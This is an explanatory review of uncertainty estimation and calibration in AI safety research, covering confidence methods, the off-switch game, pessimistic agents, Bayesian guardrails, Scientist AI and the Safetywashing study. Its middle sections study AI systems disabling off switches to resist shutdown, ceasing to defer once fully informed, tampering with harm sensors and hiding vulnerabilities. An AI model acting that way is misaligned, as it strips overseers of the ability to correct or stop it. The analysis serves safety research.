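Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) raise the second objection in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They claim that mainstream confidence methods cluster a model's answers, sorting them into groups by similarity without an answer key, and so measure how consistent those answers are with one another. On this view, developers who treat the result as a safeguard get a false sense of safety.

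The clearest case is semantic entropy, a sampling method that uses a second model to group the answers by meaning. The score is

Semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

where p is the probability of each group. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and rises as the answers scatter.

Graph methods score the similarity of every pair of answers instead of explicitly grouping them. They treat the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers. The uncertainty is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links. In effect, this sum estimates how many different meanings the answers contain.

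The table applies both formulas to a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, and G12D is a plausible wrong one. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't.

| Ten answers to the same question | Semantic entropy (natural log) | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| ten "G12C" (all right) | 0 | 1 |
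| ten "G12D" (all wrong) | 0 | 1 |
| nine "G12C", one "G12D" | 0.33 | 2 |
| six "G12C", four "G12D" | 0.67 | 2 |
| ten different answers | 2.30 | 10 |

The first two rows have identical scores, which illustrates the main objection that a model giving the same wrong answer every time looks as trustworthy as one that is always right.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(true), in which the model is shown its own answer and gives the probability that it is true. This method doesn't use repeated answers, and they concede that the mechanism differs. They argue that the model checks whether the answer falls in a region of its internal space that it associates with high belief. As evidence, they plot the internal states of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and find that high-scoring and low-scoring answers lie in separate regions. The plot is weak support, because a model that could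 recognise its own errors would also have different internal states for answers it accepted and answers it doubted.

They also tested whether the three methods pick out the same questions as uncertain. On QASC, a set of school science questions, they measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last row gives what two random lists would score on average.

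| Methods compared | Most uncertain 10% | Most uncertain 20% | Most uncertain 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and graph method | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(true) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| Graph method and P(true) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

If semantic entropy and P(true) each flagged 100 questions out of 1,000, they would have about 15 in common, against 10 by chance. An operator who sent the most uncertain answers to a human would therefore send very different answers depending on the method. Results also depend on settings within each method, such as the number of samples or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature near zero, the model repeats itself, so the samples agree whether or not they are right, and the method often does no better than chance at telling right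 answers from wrong ones.

Another difficulty in testing confidence estimates is what Chen and colleagues call the "judge problem". Nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be about an answer, so researchers check whether low confidence goes with wrong answers. For open-ended questions, somebody or something must decide which answers are wrong. Some studies count an answer as right if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, and others ask another language model. Both checks are unreliable, and moving the threshold for "right" can change which confidence method scores best.

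### Remedies, and where the criticism goes too far

Chen and colleagues want researchers to test confidence methods first on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing code that either runs or fails. For longer texts, they would split the answer into single claims and check each against search engines, databases or formal proof software. They also want a harder test than AUROC, which easy questions can inflate. They would score a method by the share of wrong answers it catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers.

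Another proposal uses conformal prediction, which MIRI's researchers rejected because it still allows a fixed share of misses. If two confidence methods both produce sets of answers that contain the right one 90% of the time, the method that gives high confidence to false answers will need larger sets, so the size of the sets reveals its confident errors. Accepting a fixed share of misses is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's principles, that a system is unsafe if it validates even one high-risk hallucination. Trivedi and Nord note that such guarantees apply to the procedure over many cases, not to any particular answer.

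The paper's title is broader than its argument supports. Chen and colleagues exempt token probabilities, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong. They dismiss token probabilities as inaccurate on free-form answers and ensembles as too expensive, but they recommend the classifiers, which include the probes that many researchers now use. Their criticism therefore applies to a popular family of methods, not to uncertainty quantification in general.

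The low overlap between methods is also poor evidence for the paper's main claim. If all three methods measured the same self-agreement, their lists should have matched closely. Low overlap doesn't show that the methods fail, either. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two methods each flag 100 of those wrong answers and no right ones. If the flags are independent, the two lists will share about 25 answers, a Jaccard similarity of 0.14. Chen and colleagues found about the same similarity between semantic entropy and the graph method, yet neither method in the example raises a false alarm. The judge problem is serious for open-ended answers but much less so for questions with known answers, where we can check whether 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence were right without knowing how sure the model should have been about each one.

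Most importantly, agreement among a model's answers can help predict whether they are correct, even though consistent answers are sometimes wrong. Doctors take a patient's temperature to help detect infection, although some infections cause no fever. The best-known paper on semantic entropy, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), set out to detect only answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is the sotorasib question. It excluded errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, systematic failures of reasoning, and cases where a model "lies" for a reward. Chen and colleagues are right that users who forget these exclusions will trust some false answers that a model gives consistently, but that is a reason to combine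 the score with other checks rather than discard it.

They also consider the defence that a confidence method should report what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. They answer that a method that faithfully reports confidence in a falsehood is "an accomplice to the error". That is fair if the aim is to stop false statements, but a researcher checking a model's honesty needs to know what the model believes.

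### Error bars on human values

Some of the uncertainty that matters for safety concerns questions with no known correct answers to check against. In *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, Charlie Steiner, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), reviewed the research on uncertainty in neural networks with such questions in mind. He imagined a model of human values that reads a description of a situation and rates how good it is, and he wanted error bars on the rating. He concluded that the literature was "less relevant to alignment than I expected", though he mostly blamed his own confused expectations.

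Aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the matter itself, has to be learned from data, and nobody has a set of correct ratings for human values. Epistemic uncertainty is closer to what is needed, but in practice researchers measure it by how much models trained in the same way disagree. A dozen models trained on the same flawed ratings could all agree on a rating that no thoughtful person would accept. Neither measure captures uncertainty about whether this was the right way to train the model.

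Steiner also doubted that calibration is a good safeguard when an AI uses search. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the highest-rated one will tend to find plans that the model overrates. If the rating is also the only measure of confidence, the AI has no separate sign that these plans are suspect.

His review is dated in one respect. Its newest references are from 2023, and it calls for testing uncertainty estimates on a transformer language model, which researchers have since done many times. Better tests don't supply the missing answer key. Shah and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to calibrate their judge against "the most reliable oversight signal available", such as the verdict of people who have had time and AI help to examine a case. The judge could then estimate how likely those people are to approve of an action. It would still have any blind spot they share,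 and Steiner's question about how an AI should interpret what people tell it would remain open.

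## The view that uncertainty should be built into what an AI wants and predicts

An AI has a reason to listen to people only if it is unsure what they want. Some researchers conclude that uncertainty should shape what a system does from the start, and that a score attached to its finished output comes too late. They propose making an agent unsure of its objective, having it act on cautious theories of the world, or building a system that predicts without pursuing goals. This approach tries to change a system's goals, so it responds to critics who worry about AI systems that knowingly do harm.

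### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would remove this incentive. In their game, the robot is considering an action and has three options:

- It acts at once and bypasses the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
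- It announces the action and waits, and the human either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It switches itself off.

The robot aims to do what is valuable to the human, but it doesn't know how valuable the action is. The human knows, although she can't write down all her preferences in advance. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0.

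Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4 points because the human stops the action only when it is harmful. Waiting has this advantage only if her decision depends on the action's value. If the switch tripped at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 point, and the robot would do better to act.

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

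| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, the gain is never negative, whatever the robot believes. Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether the action is good or bad, the gain in this example becomes

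Gain from waiting = 10 × (probability that the action is bad − probability that the human errs)

A robot that is 60% sure the action is good would therefore wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure would override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Overriding a human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. They modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

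Designers shouldn't make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be unable to tell useful actions from useless ones. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the human wants, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it produced the most value when its beliefs about those wants were calibrated, meaning it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, and an underconfident one was ineffective.

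### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting for her decision is worth 5 points. If the robot could disable the switch and then learn the action's true value from her past choices, it would get 6 points.

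A robot that defers to people only to gain information will stop deferring when they have nothing more to teach it. By then it can predict their objections and has already decided how much weight to give them. Safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital.

A robot that is certain what people want can refuse to defer without doing harm only if its original hypotheses included the right one. Suppose the designers forgot about privacy, so none of the robot's hypotheses gives it any value. When people protest about surveillance, the robot has to explain the protests some other way, perhaps by concluding that people misjudge their own interests. It could end up certain, wrong and impossible to correct, which is when people most need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this kind of error to future work.

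Another reply is that people value being in control, so a robot that serves their preferences should count disabling the switch as a loss. In the example, any loss above 1 point would make it wait. The designers would have to get the size of that loss right, and the loss would have to outweigh whatever the robot expects to gain by going ahead.

Supporters can also plausibly say that no machine will ever learn everything about human preferences, because people change their minds and meet new situations. But even an uncertain robot has less reason to defer once it is less likely to err than the person holding the switch. It may also have information that the person lacks, a situation that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines. By the formula above, such a robot defers less often to people who are poorly informed. Uncertainty about goals is therefore a good reason for a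 machine to accept correction while it is still learning, but a weak one after that.

### Acting on the worst plausible theory

An agent can also be unsure how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps many models of the world and ranks them by how plausible they are given its experience. Starting with the most plausible, it adds models to a set until together they hold a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%. It then picks the action with the best result under the worst of those models. A larger share makes the agent more pessimistic.

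Suppose a laboratory robot can use its usual solvent, which is worth 5 points under every theory, or a new one about which it has three theories:

| Theory about the new solvent | Probability | Value of using it | Chance of a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works well | 70% | 10 | 1% |
| It works, but slowly | 25% | 8 | 2% |
| It reacts with residue in the flask | 5% | −20 | 60% |

The new solvent is worth 8 points on average, so an ordinary agent would use it. A pessimistic agent that covers 90% of the probability would use it too, because it considers only the first two theories, and the worse of them gives 8. An agent that covers 99% must also consider the third theory, so it uses the usual solvent.

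This kind of pessimism also makes an agent avoid doing things that have never happened before, even if its designers never thought to forbid them. Suppose nobody has ever deleted a company's records. One theory is that deleting them would be harmless, and another is that it would be disastrous. Both fit the past data equally well. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the second theory in the set of models it considers, so it leaves the records alone. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about its set of models, such an agent is very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event.

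Most unprecedented events are harmless, though, and some are very welcome. A pessimistic agent left to itself would never try the new solvent, so it would never learn that the solvent is safe. Cohen and Hutter therefore let the agent hand control to a mentor, possibly a human. They proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less often. Plaut and colleagues later proved a result of the same form about asking for help.

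### A bound on the chance of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning to build a guardrail, a check that blocks another system's actions when they are too risky. They compare the guardrail's theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' opinions could hide a correct warning from one of them. If the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of risk from any member, it won't underestimate the true risk.

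Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the guardrail listens only to a shortlist. A theory is on the shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The result is

True chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory on the shortlist

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, which is its probability before any data came in. The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, which makes its probability unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts at 1%, δ is 5% and α is below 0.05%, there is at least a 95% chance that the theory's probability never falls below 0.05% and so it stays on the shortlist.

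The bound holds only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior weight above zero. Someone must also define harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and the guardrail must be able to compute the probabilities. The theorem doesn't require new situations to resemble old ones. Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler version for data that come from one fixed source. In that version, checking the single theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm is sufficient after enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

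The bound can block harmless actions because a single pessimistic theory is enough to stop one. Suppose the laboratory allows actions with up to a 10% chance of fire. Averaged over the three theories, the new solvent's risk is 4.2%. With α at 0.1, the third theory is left off the shortlist, the highest remaining estimate is 2%, and the robot may use the solvent. With α at 0.04, the third theory is on the shortlist, and its 60% estimate blocks the solvent even though the theory is probably false.

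Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if the payout is too high, which represents cases where profit conflicts with safety. The payouts depended on ten hidden yes-or-no features, giving 1,024 theories that started out equally likely. A 95% guarantee would require α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound gives a guarantee that averaging lacks, but in this experiment the guarantee was of little use at any setting where the agent could still do much.

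Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If every action had exactly a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A 10% limit on each action is therefore much weaker than a 10% limit on the whole run.

The shortlist could also help against tampering. Suppose an agent could disable the sensor that records harm. Under one theory, harm is what really happens, and under another, it is what the sensor records. Both make the same predictions until the sensor fails, so the data can't separate them until then. A cautious enough shortlist contains both. If the theory based on what really happens counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

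### Scientist AI

An agent with guardrails of this kind still has goals, and it might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a powerful system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this "Scientist AI", which is meant to understand the world without trying to change it. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design, which has three stages.

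1. Software labels the training data to separate facts from claims. The statement that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" goes in as something the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025. Whether it is true is a separate question, to which the system must assign a probability.
2. Training produces a Predictor that estimates the probability of any statement, given the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which weighs all the theories of the world that still fit the evidence instead of committing to one. The training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, and developers may not choose between versions on that basis either.
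3. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, supplies any goals and plans. It asks the Predictor how likely a proposed action or answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if the odds of harm rise too much compared with doing nothing.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a Scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the patch and 1 in 100 with it, the patch multiplies the odds of harm by about ten, and the Scaffold compares that increase with its limit. The paper also recommends independent checks alongside the Predictor.

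Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because its answers depend on the data and the prior, not on the effects an answer would have. Such a system can still be wrong, but it has no motive to mislead. The sceptics' main example is an AI programmer that hides a vulnerability while giving calibrated estimates. That programmer does have a motive to mislead, so this proposal addresses the example more directly than a confidence score could.

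Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a large, difficult harm would require many false all-clears that fit together, which random errors are very unlikely to produce. Their theorem is

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that both are, because dangerous patterns are rare and training gives no signal that leads towards them. The argument is reasonable, but the case for safety depends almost entirely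 on it.

The theorem also covers only harm from hidden goals. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data or limited computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. DeepMind's plan also addresses misalignment but not mistakes.

One possible objection is that the Predictor could hold beliefs that never appear in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system must put its reasoning into plain statements, each with a probability, and that training penalises statements that don't support the conclusion. They concede that this check might miss beliefs the system cannot put into words.

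Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, while a reassuring forecast might also come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the Scaffold has to choose between such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want the Scaffold to follow written rules that people can audit, but whoever writes those rules has to judge which outcome is better.

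By late 2026, LawZero had published much more theory than working technology. The safety argument specifies what the labelling software must do but doesn't include a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model because it may have picked up human drives from its training text, although they say experiments with one could provide evidence. LawZero has published tests on existing models, including one showing that models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, but these don't test a Scientist AI. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, which will pay for a larger team and more computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to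 demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that their first use will be as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

### What the designs need in order to work

All the Bayesian proposals need a posterior, and computing one exactly is feasible only for small problems. The slot machine example had 1,024 theories, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number, and 300 features would give more theories than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the posterior. AISI points to GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample explanations in proportion to how plausible they are, but says that nobody knows how to check efficiently how accurate the approximation is. An approximation may be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where a guardrail matters most.

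The prior is hard to choose. A common option gives shorter theories more weight, for example by halving the weight for each additional bit needed to write the theory down. A broad prior like this is more likely to include the true theory, but it gives each theory so little weight that the harm bound becomes very strict. If the true theory takes 100 bits, α has to be below δ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and almost any theory of similar length that fits the data and predicts harm will be shortlisted. A narrower prior blocks fewer harmless actions but is more likely to leave out the true theory. Designers can't calculate the right α, because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which they haven't identified.

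Bengio and colleagues assume that the Scientist AI can represent a correct theory. They point out that natural language, mathematics and computer code can express every known scientific model. But a network of limited size won't necessarily give a theory the right weight just because the theory can be written down. If a learner can't represent a correct theory, then with plenty of data from one fixed source it settles on the theories statistically closest to the truth. Those theories may predict ordinary cases very well and still be wrong about the rare event the guardrail is meant to prevent.

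## Whether better calibration is safety progress or capability progress

AI models make fewer mistakes as they become more capable, even without safety research. If their calibration also improves with capability, calibration research only speeds up progress that would have happened anyway, and a company could present an ordinary product improvement as a contribution to safety. If it doesn't, someone has to work on calibration deliberately.

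### The *Safetywashing* test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to find out which kinds of safety research fall into which group. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve capability benchmarks, which test skills such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.
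2. They combined the twelve scores into one capabilities score per model, using the first principal component. This is a weighted sum that gives more weight to the benchmarks that best separate the models. It captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares two rankings and is 100% if the models come in the same order in both, around zero if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if one tends to reverse the other.

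Ren and colleagues counted any correlation with capabilities below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Among chat models, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capabilities, so it behaved like another capability benchmark. Resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

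For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy in place of the capabilities score. They tested language models on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and a separate set of vision models on classifying photographs. They compared two measures, the Brier score and root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. A positive correlation means that more accurate models did better on the measure.

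| Correlation with accuracy | Chat models | Base models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Ranking models by Brier score is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy, while RMS calibration error measures something other than accuracy. RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models than in the base models, which suggests that the training that makes a model pleasant to use also harms its calibration.

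In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues concluded that the Brier score is prone to safetywashing and that RMS calibration error is much less so. Woodside and Hendrycks had already advised safety researchers in 2022 not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration. Hendrycks is an author of both, so the recommendations aren't independent, but the later one is supported by data.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

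Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence c, and suppose that a share a of them are right. Each right answer scores (1 − c)² and each wrong one scores c², so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The first part on the right-hand side is the calibration term, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second, the refinement term, depends only on how often these answers are right and is largest when half of them are. Averaging the sum of the two terms over all the model's answers gives the model's Brier score, and the square root of the averaged calibration term is its RMS calibration error.

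Suppose model A assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, while model B assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The last column shows model A with its confidence corrected to 90%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model A, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
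| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated and model A is overconfident, yet model A has a much better Brier score. Removing all of model A's overconfidence improves its score by only 0.01, but raising a calibrated model's accuracy from 60% to 90% improves it by 0.15. The Brier score is still fair for comparing calibration methods on a single model, as Ren and colleagues note, because accuracy then stays the same.

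The refinement term reflects discrimination as well as accuracy, though. If model B gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one, it would still be right 60% of the time, but its refinement term would fall from 0.24 to zero. Operators need discrimination to decide which answers to check, but RMS calibration error measures neither discrimination nor accuracy. So showing that calibration error is separate from capability doesn't show that discrimination, the more useful property, is separate too.

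### How far to trust the correlations

The study tested only open-weight language models available by mid-2024, with between 0.5 billion and 180 billion parameters. Commercial models have since become much more capable, and the correlations may have changed. Some of the same researchers acknowledge this in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), where they note that TruthfulQA scores seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than among stronger ones.

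Another objection is that the main calibration figures for language models come from a single dataset. This is only partly fair, since Ren and colleagues write that the results barely changed on two others, one about everyday physical reasoning and one about medicine. But all three are multiple-choice tests, and people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a property valuable for safety. The number of semicolons in a model's answers, for example, may have no correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this. Their test can identify benchmarks that mostly measure capability, but showing that the others matter for safety takes a separate argument.

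On the forum, the commenter nostalgebraist questioned the use of correlation. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 50.0 to 50.5 as models go from weak to strong, without ever falling. The correlation is perfect, but the gain is too small for any company to advertise. Safetywashing depends on the slope, meaning how much the score rises with capability. adamk, one of the authors, largely agreed, and added that if scores vary little between models, a targeted safety method will usually stand out.

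Another commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation by itself. Researchers could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. adamk replied that the correlations are a starting point for asking which problems will persist as models grow, and that comparisons make the most sense among models trained in similar ways.

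### Scale, preference training and reasoning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how much 50 sampled answers to each question agreed in meaning. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

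The way base models learn may explain why they tend to be better calibrated than models trained on preferences. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would improve its text predictions, and ordinary training tends to find such easy improvements. Preference training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers people like, doesn't push models towards calibration in this way. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the base version and a version tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences was much worse.

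Reasoning can also raise accuracy while harming calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models work through school mathematics problems step by step, the most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives, so the models were underconfident. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a popular method of training reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers also degrades calibration. It proposes a modified reward that accounts for uncertainty and reports high accuracy and good calibration, though mainly on mathematics.

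Scale may slowly improve the calibration of base models when they write longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how uncertain a model is about each next word with how badly it predicts real text. On ordinary text, the mismatch shrinks so slowly that ten times as much training data would remove only about a fifth of it. Larger models seemed to do better on computer code.

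When models state their confidence as a number, the calibration measure that Ren and colleagues recommend can become a capability measure too. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. Larger models had much lower calibration error because they were right more often, not because they expressed more doubt. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. If a model is always 100% sure, its calibration error is exactly its error rate.

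Shen then corrected the stated confidence with Platt scaling, which used 200 questions with known answers to fit a curve that maps stated confidence to the actual chance of being right. One 1-billion-parameter model's calibration error on science questions fell from 0.687 to 0.030. The correction changes neither the answers nor their order by confidence, so accuracy and discrimination stay the same. The Spearman correlations below, calculated from Shen's results for the eleven models, show the effect.

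| Correlation with accuracy | Science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Calibration error after correction | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.51 | 0.81 |

With only eleven models, the smaller correlations could be due to chance, but calibration error clearly tracks accuracy closely before the correction and barely does after it. Discrimination may depend on capability more than corrected calibration does, although nostalgebraist's point about slope applies here. In the Qwen family, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 22% to 79% between the smallest and largest models, while AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At least among these small models, greater capability improves discrimination but leaves it poor.

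The correlation with accuracy is also high for the much more capable commercial models in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, counting one model at three levels of reasoning effort as three. The Spearman correlation with accuracy is 0.91 for the Brier score and 0.81 for calibration error. Because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration diverge. But they base this on Brier scores, and the top two models both scored 0.103.

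A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question provides better evidence that calibration doesn't always rise with accuracy. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, fewer than most of the models, but had a calibration error of 0.053, lower than any model's. One person is a very small sample, but the result at least shows that good calibration doesn't require the highest accuracy.

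### Would companies do this work anyway?

Even if calibration is separate from capability, safety researchers add little by working on it when companies would do the work anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that companies would, because unreliable products are worth less. Reliable confidence estimates can also save money. ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that a system could send only the difficult questions to a stronger model, or use extra computing power only when needed.

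Other incentives favour confident guessing. Accuracy costs money, as the G2 executive told Axios, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks companies compete on reward guessing. The higher calibration error in the chat models is consistent with this, since developers had prepared those versions for users. Developers may not have known or cared that this preparation worsened calibration, and either would suggest that few customers were asking for better calibration.

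The *ConfidenceBench* results for successive releases are some evidence of what companies have done since:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
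| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 |

The latest model in each line is the best calibrated, so calibration has improved during commercial development. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the calibration error halved while accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so the model's confidence must have changed as well. We can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic trained for this or got it as a side effect. Calibration got worse in Google's cheaper line, where the error was 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite against 0.188 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two may not be direct equivalents.

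For a narrow task with known answers, a hospital or law firm can itself collect a few hundred checked examples and correct the model's confidence, as Shen did, so it hardly matters what the developers do. Improving average calibration on familiar tasks is therefore a poor use of safety researchers' time.

The correction doesn't carry over from one task to another, however. When Shen used a simpler method called temperature scaling on a 7-billion-parameter model, the best setting left a stated confidence of 95% almost unchanged on science questions but cut it to about 58% on TruthfulQA. A general chatbot may get either kind of question, and there are no examples with checked answers for situations that haven't happened yet. Safety researchers have a better case for working on discrimination and on confidence under distribution shift or adversarial attack, which Woodside and Hendrycks considered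 highly neglected in 2022.

### What would settle it

A developer could test whether these harder properties come with capability by training models of several sizes with the same method and letting outsiders measure their calibration error and AUROC on unfamiliar questions. If AUROC rose steeply with size, without any training aimed at it, safety researchers could leave the problem to capability research. If AUROC stayed low in the largest models, and a targeted method raised it without changing their capabilities score, the improvement would be separate from capability. The comparison should include models of equal accuracy, because otherwise an overconfident model can look better calibrated just by being right more often.

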